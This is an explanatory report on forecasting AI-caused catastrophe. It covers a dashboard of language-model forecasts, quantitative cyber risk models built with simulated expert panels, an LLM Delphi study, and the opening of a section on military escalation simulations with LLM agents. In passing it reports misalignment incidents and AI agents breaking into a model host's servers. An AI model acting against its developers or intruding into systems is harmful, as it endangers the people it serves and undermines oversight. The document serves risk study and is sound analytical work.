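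At launch, the median of the four models' forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of four forecasts is the midpoint of the middle two, so the other two must add up to about 12%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be much below 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them. A plain average would have been about 5.25%. If Opus 5 had answered 0.001%, the average would have fallen to about 4.9%, but the median would still have been 6%. A reader who suspects that Opus 5 is the better forecaster will find the separate forecasts more useful than the median.

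### Deaths, illness and money on one scale

AIRO's headline questions are about events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. It also forecasts the chance that AI will help disempower humanity, and the cumulative harm from smaller incidents. These include human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. The economist Tim Harford describes in the Financial Times a range of losses that starts at about a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

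An incident total can reach a threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which implies $2.2 million per death. If losses from cyber-enabled crime stayed at the FBI's 2025 figure of nearly $21 billion a year and AI played a part in all of them, they would pass $220 billion in about ten and a half years, even if no one died. A forecast for the "100,000 deaths" level can therefore be high even if hardly anyone expects mass casualties. The institute warns that these are not forecasts of deaths alone.

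The dollar-per-death rate matters when comparing AIRO with other studies. LEAP's threshold for its smaller harm event, 50 deaths or $100 billion, equates to $2 billion per death. The threshold in MIT's Delphi study, a million deaths or $100 billion, equates to $100,000 per death. The thresholds determine which events count, though they were not meant to put a price on a life. A cyberattack that did $150 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet both thresholds but fall short of AIRO's $220 billion. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people and did little economic damage would count for LEAP and AIRO but not for MIT.

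The same rate would make no sense for the headline questions. At $2.2 million per death, the deaths of a tenth of humanity would be equivalent to about $1,800 trillion, or roughly fifteen years of world economic output.

### The launch forecasts beside the experts'

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the first published forecasts on September 10, 2026. LEAP's experts had answered similar questions between May 19 and June 10. The table gives the medians the institute published for both groups.

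| Catastrophe and forecasters | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI-caused, LEAP experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause, LEAP experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts'. The models' forecasts may reflect faster AI progress, but that can't explain the whole gap. When LEAP also asked its experts to assume that AI would match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their medians were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. AIRO's headline forecasts for those dates are slightly higher, even though they aren't conditional on any pace of progress. For 2030, the models' forecast is lower, at 0.47%, compared with 1% for the experts assuming rapid progress.

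The wording may explain some of the difference. AIRO's questions cover catastrophes in which AI is the proximate cause, while LEAP's question is whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period will die in an AI-related catastrophe by the end of it. Timing may also contribute. Between the survey and the launch, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and experts might well have given higher figures afterwards. The institute could easily settle this by asking both groups AIRO's exact questions in the same week.

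AI also makes up a larger share of the total risk in the models' forecasts than in the experts'. Dividing AIRO's 2050 medians gives AI about 71% of all catastrophic risk (6 out of 8.5), compared with 48% for the experts (2 out of 4.2). When the Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for each expert separately, for the period to 2100, the median was 67% assuming rapid AI progress and roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. If the models' forecasts reflect the same reasoning, part of the 71% could depend on when AI's involvement in, for example, a pandemic counts as the proximate cause.

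Four models are also a small sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* is a 2026 survey of models' estimates whose title is its main result.

### Did the 2050 forecast fall?

Harford's September 23 column gives three figures from AIRO. The chance that AI kills about a billion people is "less than 0.5 per cent" by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%. The 2030 and any-cause figures match the launch values, but the 2050 figure for AI is lower than the 6% the institute published twelve days earlier.

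A change in one model's forecast could cause a fall of that size. Suppose the two middle forecasts at launch were both 6%, and one of them dropped to 3.5% in the next weekly run. The median would then fall from 6% to 4.75%. The model might have found different articles or produced a different answer on a second attempt.

But the forecast for all causes stayed at 8.5%. If the AI forecast fell below 5%, the probability left for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else rose from 2.5 percentage points to more than 3.5 in under two weeks. That is possible, because medians of separate questions can move independently, but an error in Harford's column is at least as likely. His figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the forecast moved.

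Later movements will be harder to interpret because the forecasters themselves change. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and that the two were level on the ECI. Under AIRO's selection rule, new models like these should replace their predecessors once they are eligible. Suppose again that the middle forecasts are both 6%, and that a successor to GPT-6 Astra forecasts 2% where the old model forecast 7.5%. The median falls from 6% to 4% even though nothing has happened in the world. Statisticians who replace an item in a price index usually record the old and new items side by side for a while, and AIRO could do the same by running outgoing models for a few more weeks.

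### Turning the forecasts into yearly risk

AIRO's forecasts are cumulative, so the 12.3% for 2100 includes the 6% for 2050. Converting them into an average yearly risk for each period shows when the risk is greatest. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 99.53% through 2030 and 94% through 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.9444, the chance that a world that reaches 2031 without a catastrophe also avoids one through 2050. The twentieth root of 0.9444 is about 0.9971, so the average risk from 2031 to 2050 is 0.29% a year.

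The same calculation for each period gives:

| Period | AI-caused, per year | Any cause, per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% |

On the dashboard, the yearly risk from AI rises about fourteenfold after the first twelve months, doubles again after 2030, and halves after 2050. The LEAP experts' medians follow a similar pattern but vary much less, at about 0.07% a year to the end of 2030, 0.09% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.06% afterwards.

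These rates also make it easier to compare AIRO with estimates for other dates. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Extending AIRO's rates to September 2036 gives about 2% for a much less extreme outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. That 2% is based on four models, two of them from Anthropic.

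The early rise is easy to defend because more capable systems have yet to arrive, and twelve months is little time for a catastrophe to begin and kill 800 million people. The decline after 2050 needs more explanation, and at least two reasonable arguments support it.

The most dangerous time may be while AI is advancing faster than people can adapt. Experts on both sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed that rapid progress adds to the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adjust. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If so, a world that reaches 2050 should have better safeguards than the world of 2035.

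The other argument is that the average yearly risk can fall even if the world becomes no safer. Suppose there is a 15% chance that advanced AI poses a constant 2.4% risk of catastrophe every year from 2031, and an 85% chance that it poses no such risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 15% × (1 − 0.976²⁰), or about 5.8%, by 2050, and 15% × (1 − 0.976⁷⁰), or about 12.3%, by 2100. These are almost exactly AIRO's forecasts. The average yearly risk falls because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is harmless.

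The decline in yearly risk could also be an accident. A model that answers separate questions about 2050 and 2100 may do so without ever calculating the yearly risk its answers imply. It may give 6% for 2050 and roughly double that for 2100 because 2100 is further away. A short rationale can contain good reasons for both numbers without any argument that the yearly risk should halve. Readers should check the rationales for that argument before treating the decline as a considered forecast.

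Taking medians makes this worse, because the median for 2050 and the median for 2100 may come from different models. The combined curve could have a peak that no individual model forecast. A simple check would be to ask each model for the risk in 2040 alone and in 2075 alone, then compare the answers with the rates its cumulative forecasts imply.

Subtracting the AI column from the all-causes column gives the yearly risk from everything else, which varies oddly. It is 0.03% in the first twelve months, 0.18% from then until the end of 2030, and about 0.10% in both later periods. There is no obvious reason for nuclear war and natural pandemics to become six times as likely in late 2027 and then less likely again. The first figure is low partly because some disasters act slowly. A famine after a nuclear war, for example, might take more than a year to kill so many people. AI might also contribute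 to some catastrophes without being the direct cause. But neither of these obviously explains why the risk is highest in the late 2020s, and the most likely reason may be that the models' very small probabilities aren't precisely consistent with each other.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also links the risk to AI capabilities. Each model first forecasts the highest ECI score that any AI system will have in six months. It then forecasts catastrophes again, assuming the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast. On September 10, the median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176.

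Each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 went up when the model assumed the score would be at the 75th percentile of its own predictions, a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the combined increase at a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The models had different 75th percentiles for the ECI score, so the factor doesn't correspond to any particular score. One model might have assumed 178 and another 182. The factor also isn't comparable with the effect of rapid progress in the LEAP survey, where the experts' median for 2030 rose more than twelvefold. The experts were comparing two very different scenarios for 2030, while the models were only responding to a moderately surprising benchmark score a few months away.

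Coherent conditional forecasts must average to the unconditional one. If a multiplier of 1.42 is about right for the upper half of possible scores, the forecasts for the lower half should average 0.58 times the headline figure, or 0.27%, because half of 1.42 plus half of 0.58 is 1. A model's forecasts would be inconsistent if they rose after a high score but stayed the same after a low one.

Models may not work through these assumptions properly. Astral Codex Ten reports that, according to people at the institute, telling a model to pretend it agrees with people who expect very rapid AI progress doesn't work, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the view implies. The factor of 1.42 could partly reflect the same tendency.

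The capability forecasts may be too low, since Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The ECI forecast will resolve in March 2027. If the score is well above 176, the institute could tell the September models and check whether their forecasts rise as much as their conditional answers implied.

### Why the factor is not the effect of a policy

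An invented example shows why the conditional forecasts behind the 1.42 don't imply that a law slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a similar proportion.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are racing each other and cutting back on safety work, and a 50% chance that they are being careful. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.8% if they are racing and 0.2% if they are careful, so the overall risk is 0.5%. Racing also raises the chance of a high ECI score from 20% to 80%, but the score itself has no effect on the risk.

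After a high score, there is an 80% chance that the companies are racing. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.68%, which is 1.36 times the overall figure and close to AIRO's factor. But a law that held scores down and left the companies racing would not reduce the risk in this example. A law that stopped the racing would cut the risk to 0.2%, a much bigger reduction than one would expect from the factor.

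Capability probably does affect the risk directly, since a more capable system can do more damage. But 1.42 combines this effect with everything else a high score would indicate about the world, so we can't tell from it how large the direct effect is.

The institute's white paper on AIRO also presents forecasts that are conditional on policy scenarios. The institute calls these forecasts preliminary. The same problem can be worse with them because governments don't adopt policies at random. Governments might be most likely to halt AI development just after a near-disaster. The risk in worlds with a halt could then be higher than in worlds without one, even if every halt made people safer. A useful policy forecast has to compare worlds that are alike except for the policy.

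Astral Codex Ten describes a way to better estimate a policy's effect. A forecaster can add the likely common causes to the question, such as whether companies are racing or whether there has been a recent accident, and then compare forecasts in which only the policy differs. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but for a language model the main obstacle is expense. At least one company already tries something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important cause.

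Testing such forecasts is difficult because history happens only once. The institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to compare the decision's actual effect with a model's forecast. A model that mistakes correlation for causation in Freeciv would probably do so with AI policy too. Success would be less informative than failure, because Freeciv has fixed rules and a model can learn from the outcomes of thousands of games.

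### What the dashboard can be used for

The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people. Its case is strongest for work people can't do in practice, such as repeating the same large set of questions every week. But frequent updates don't make the underlying method more reliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk don't come from a validated model or method. One of the essay's authors advises LEAP and supports quantitative forecasting in general.

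Harford is more hopeful about the smaller thresholds. People can observe losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and he thinks these might reveal something about the larger risks. At least some forecasts of such losses could be scored before 2030. But he doubts whether a probability helps anyone decide what to do. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996) about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have left them with the wrong products.

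AIRO partly avoids this problem by giving separate forecasts for epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment. A health ministry could use them to see whether epidemics account for a growing share of the danger in the models' forecasts. To choose between screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines, it would also need to know which steps lead to an epidemic and how much each measure would reduce the chance of each step.

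## Estimating a risk step by step with panels of language models

A risk model estimates each step that leads to a harm, which gives detail that a single probability leaves out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, which is the source of a risk, from the harm it may lead to. An AI system's ability to write malware is a hazard. The harm also depends on who gets hold of the system, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves, so a test score for writing malware is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. Most of the other inputs can't be observed directly, and researchers have begun asking panels of language models to estimate them.

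### How errors multiply

The expected yearly damage from deliberate attacks is the number of groups that attack, times the number of attempts each group makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the cost of a success. In an invented example, 100 groups make 2 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million.

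Now suppose AI lets each group make 3 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%. The damage rises to 100 × 3 × 0.08 × $1 million = $24 million. Separate estimates for each step, which a single forecast of total damage doesn't provide, let us calculate the effect of a defence. Bringing the success rate back down to 5% would cut the damage to $15 million, removing $9 million of the $14 million increase.

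The method's weakness is that it also multiplies errors. An analyst who overestimates each of the four factors by 20% gets a result 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times too high, so $24 million becomes about $50 million. If she overestimates two factors by 20% and underestimates the other two by 20%, the errors nearly cancel and the result is only 8% too low. If a panel's members all lean the same way, their errors don't cancel like this.

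Splitting an attack into steps makes each probability easier to judge, but errors can compound when the estimates are multiplied. An attack with five necessary steps, each with a 55% chance of success, succeeds about 5% of the time. At 60% per step, it succeeds 7.8% of the time. An error of five percentage points at every step would therefore change the result by about as much as AI raised it in the example. When attackers have alternative routes, they fail only if every route fails. If they can get in by tricking an employee (30%) or through a software flaw (20%), and the two are independent, their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

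Factors also tend to rise together. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers hardly at all, so that they make 2 attempts with a 5% success rate, or to help them a lot, so that they make 4 attempts with an 11% success rate. Multiplying the averages, 3 attempts and 8%, again gives $24 million. But the two cases cost $10 million and $44 million, which average $27 million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that most current models assume factors are independent. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and someone would have to estimate each relationship.

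### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI described how to build such models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock or steal its data and demand payment.

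To choose its scenarios, SaferAI generated hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and attack types, then discarded the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. It divided each remaining attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds, and experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attackers completed the one before.

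The next step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. SaferAI took its figures from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but SaferAI tested only one reviewer, and he might not have noticed smaller errors.

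To connect the baseline to AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. It then asked experts what the attackers' chance of success, or the number of groups attacking, would be if an AI system could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones. Once experts have answered for every task, anyone can use a new system's benchmark results to look up the estimated risk.

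This stops working when a system can solve all the tasks, because a better system would get the same score. The best AI systems could already solve most of Cybench by the end of 2025. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks depend on.

The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Between rounds, they discussed their reasons in a workshop moderated by superforecasters. A model of this kind can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

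For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five personas, or imaginary experts described in the prompts. SaferAI prompted the model to analyse the benchmark task, make an estimate, check it for over- and underconfidence, and consider what the estimate would mean in practice. SaferAI used one round because a further round had hardly changed the quality of the estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

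The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer turns each estimate into a range of possible values, draws one value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this until it has a distribution of yearly damage. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, so if one expert expects both more attackers and a higher success rate, the simulation uses those two estimates together.

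### When a narrow range looks like lower risk

The width of an expert's range affects the average damage as well as the uncertainty around it. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If an expert's best guess is $1 million and the distribution runs from $0.5 million to $5 million, the mean is about $1.58 million. If the distribution instead runs from $0.8 million to $1.2 million, the mean is $1 million, or 37% lower.

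This helps explain why the AI systems available in late 2025 appeared to lower the estimated risk from espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, even though they raised it in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean even though the experts gave no argument that attacks would do less damage.

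The models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offers them for experts to criticise.

### How the simulated experts compared with human ones

SaferAI also ran its simulated panel on the ransomware model to compare the panel's answers with those of the nine human experts. The panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and dollar amounts were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

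These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success are each half the human panel's, its estimate of total damage is an eighth of the human one, even with the same estimated chance of success. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplies total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

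It isn't clear whether the simulated experts or the human experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts gave little weight to success in hacking competitions as evidence of success in real attacks, which is defensible. The human experts made some plain mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to be adjusting, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability.

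Another mistake was that the simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of risk when the AI system could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. Their estimates may have depended on how relevant each task seemed to the attack, and not on the easier tasks the system could also solve. SaferAI suggests that its ranking of the tasks may instead have been wrong, or that the human experts' estimates rose with task difficulty only because they saw all the tasks together.

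The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less, which can hide the outcomes that matter most. Suppose five human experts estimate yearly damage at $5 million, $8 million, $10 million, $20 million and $60 million, and five simulated experts estimate it at $8 million, $9 million, $10 million, $11 million and $12 million. Both panels have a median of $10 million, but the mean is $20.6 million for the human panel and $10 million for the simulated one. One of the five human experts expects damage above $50 million, while nothing in the simulated estimates suggests that such damage is possible. In the ransomware study, the human experts' distributions developed longer tails as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems in use. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern.

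### A Delphi panel made up of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) went further, using language models for every role in a Delphi study, including the mediator, and proposed a way to test the results. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report with many others, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

For questions about cyberattacks, the panel has five personas: a defender with ten years in a security operations centre, a specialist in reverse-engineering malware, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five receive the same question and evidence. In the first round, each gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.

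A mediator, another run of the language model, then summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement. It doesn't identify which panelist made which argument or recommend a number. The panelists read the summary and revise or confirm their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz combine single-value answers with a mean, or with a median if the values are skewed. They pool whole distributions with equal weight.

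A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three or four months. GPT-5.1 repeated SaferAI's ransomware study in about 11 minutes for $11. At that price, researchers can change one piece of evidence or one word in a question and rerun the whole panel.

People can't directly check estimates of latent quantities, so Lorenz and Fritz ask whether the method meets two conditions that any reliable estimator would have to meet. Its estimates should be accurate on similar quantities that people can measure, and they should improve when the panel gets relevant evidence and worsen when it loses that evidence. Failing either test rules the method out, but passing both doesn't prove that it works, because it may still be inaccurate on the latent quantities. Agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons count as supporting evidence.

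### Predicting a missing benchmark score

To test the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz took published results on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. One of the benchmarks, CyberGym, tests whether AI systems can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. When the hidden score was GPT-4o's on Cybench, one panelist reasoned that it should be well below Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 60%, probably below Claude Opus's 38% and above o3-mini's 22.5%, and estimated about 30%.

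The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual scores, and the average error in percentage points. The simple baseline is the mean of the scores the panel could see.

| Benchmark | Baseline error | GPT-5.1: correlation, error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.95, 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.98, 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 0.91, 5.6 | 0.93, 4.9 |

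Both models did far better than the baseline, and two models with openly available weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as those two. Llama-4 Maverick did noticeably worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74. These tests used one round and no mediator, so they evaluate the models' estimates but not the Delphi discussion.

Differences between types of task inflate the BountyBench correlations. The benchmark has separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities, and AI systems are far better at repairing them than at finding them. Using only the average score for each type of task as the estimate would give a correlation of 0.79. Within each type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

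To test how the panel used evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. It can be negative because a panel that has only numbers will guess near the average of the scores it can see, and that average is lower when the hidden score is high. Restoring the names of the AI systems brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark without naming the systems barely helped.

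The panels passed the second test. They knew roughly how good Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o3-mini were and used that knowledge to place a third system between them, rather than just reciting published results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without supplying any other results, the errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three or four times as large as in the main test. On results published after the models' training data ended, the errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

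The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the true score fell inside the plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. A SaferAI-style model needs ranges, though, and if they are too narrow, the simulation will understate the chance of very high damage.

### Why real harm is harder to estimate

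Predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating how many criminal groups will use AI. The panel gets up to 22 comparable scores for the same set of tasks, and AI systems that do well on one such test usually do well on others. There is no comparable set of data on crime at earlier levels of AI capability. A benchmark score also must fall between 0% and 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit and depends on policing, profits and how defenders respond.

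An average error of five percentage points is small if the true score is 60%. But if attackers succeed 5% of the time, an estimate five points too high doubles the expected damage, and one five points too low reduces it to zero.

Risk models also have to cover AI systems more capable than any that exist. On CyberGym, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden system was better than every system it had been shown. A panel estimating the risk from next year's AI is always in that position.

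### Three expert studies, repeated

Lorenz and Fritz also gave the panels questions that human experts had answered. One set came from a March 2025 SaferAI study on whether attackers would succeed in developing malware. The chance was 25% without AI, and experts estimated how much it would rise with AI systems able to solve five increasingly difficult Cybench tasks. Two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's panel differed from it by 12.8. Matching one human group is fairly weak evidence of accuracy when the groups disagree this much.

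For SaferAI's ransomware model, the panels' estimates were again close to the human experts' on probabilities but differed on counts. The table shows the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest task. The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
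| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's panel implies about 13 times as many attempts as the human experts and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1's panel, even before the chance of success and the damage are estimated. SaferAI's panel, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to give lower estimates than the human experts for such quantities. How high a simulated panel's estimates are therefore depends heavily on the model used.

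The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap between their estimates. Both panels named the same limits on the growth of ransomware, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. But GPT-5.1's first-round estimates implied that these limits would hold the number of groups to about 2.7 times the baseline, while Opus 4.1's implied about 18 times.

The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will contribute to sea-level rise. Human experts had made these estimates for a 2019 paper, so the language models may have seen the results in training. Even so, both panels of models gave a median of about 65 mm for 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. For 2300, the two model panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

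Lorenz and Fritz then reran GPT-5.1's panel with measurements made after 2018. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, including a drop from 1,178 mm to 941 mm for 2300 under strong warming. The new measurements covered a few years and were within a fraction of a millimetre of the earlier trend, so it is hard to see why they should change a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim the revision was the right size. Their second condition requires a panel to respond to evidence, but a panel could meet it and still respond far too strongly.

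### The ransom question

In the ransomware study, the panels' estimates of the average ransom started at about $180,000 for the least capable AI, while the human experts' started at $550,000. The difference came from which victims they counted. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. Four of the five panelists in each panel multiplied the two figures to get $165,000, which counts victims who pay nothing as zero. The human experts gave the average among those who pay.

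The panelists' interpretation of the wording was reasonable. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the amount paid by victims who pay, every panelist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. If a risk model already includes the 30% chance of payment as a separate step, entering $165,000 counts that chance twice and makes the estimated cost of ransoms 70% too low. SaferAI's simulated experts also estimated quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did, so the same ambiguity may have affected them, though the match could be a coincidence.

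Discussion between rounds made the problem worse in one panel. One Opus 4.1 panelist had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and one much higher estimate, that panelist cut its figure to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were answering a different question. A mediator that looked for the reason behind an outlier, as the supervisor in Bridgewater's system does, might have found the ambiguity before the panel converged.

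### Five personas, one model

Lorenz and Fritz found that the personas, which are meant to supply the variety of a human panel, have a fairly small effect. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points on average.

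Human panels also converge after discussion, but they keep more of their disagreement. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of relative spread in the ransomware study, the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55, Opus 4.1's panel from 0.49 to 0.19, and GPT-5.1's from 0.10 to 0.08. The final spread of a simulated panel is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain an estimate is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models. Even agreement between models is weak evidence, since they learned from much of the same text.

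A risk analyst with a limited budget would therefore do better to run the same questions on several models than to write more personas. For the number of ransomware groups, using several models would at least have shown that the answer might be 27 or 175.

### What the workshop concluded

Experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling were divided on simulated panels. Some objected that the approach was new and lacked empirical support, but there was strong interest in testing it, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybercrime, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom are SaferAI staff, conclude that simulated experts show promise but still need rigorous validation. They recommend combining simulated and human experts in a structured process such as Delphi.

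Part of the concern is circularity, since the systems that estimate the risk are of the same kind as those that pose it. Another part is legitimacy, since officials might be less willing to base a rule on a simulated panel's numbers than on a human panel's, even if both were equally accurate. The report gives comparing different language models a higher research priority than comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the choice of model matters more than the persona.

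Several of the workshop's concerns apply to risk models whether people or language models supply the numbers. Participants doubted that adding steps makes a model more accurate when nobody has good data for those steps. Small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse a model's conclusions, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check the results against. But two models may give different estimates of the total damage and still give the same answer about which defence would prevent most of it, which is enough for many decisions.

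Researchers can test some of the steps. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI system and others none, and compare how well the two groups do on a hacking task. If modellers assumed that AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 8%, and it rises to 20% in the study, they know which number to change. Researchers can't run such studies with state-sponsored spies or with AI systems that don't exist yet.

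A risk model also describes a fixed attack on a fixed defence, but real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, sometimes within hours. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating risk models often or using simulations in which separate agents respond to each other.

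## Simulating companies and states with language-model agents

In an agent simulation, each side can respond to what the others do, which a risk model with fixed steps doesn't allow. Older simulations calculate each side's moves from equations, while newer ones use a language model to generate the actions of each company, government or general.

### One simulated day

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built an early example with models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight agents running on the same model each governed a fictional country named after a colour. The researchers gave every country a short history and a set of goals, loosely modelled on real powers, so some countries wanted to overturn the world order and others wanted to keep it. A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing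 a day.

On each turn, an agent read what had happened so far and how numbers such as GDP and military capacity had changed. It then wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. It could also send as many messages as it liked, including messages to one country that the others couldn't see.

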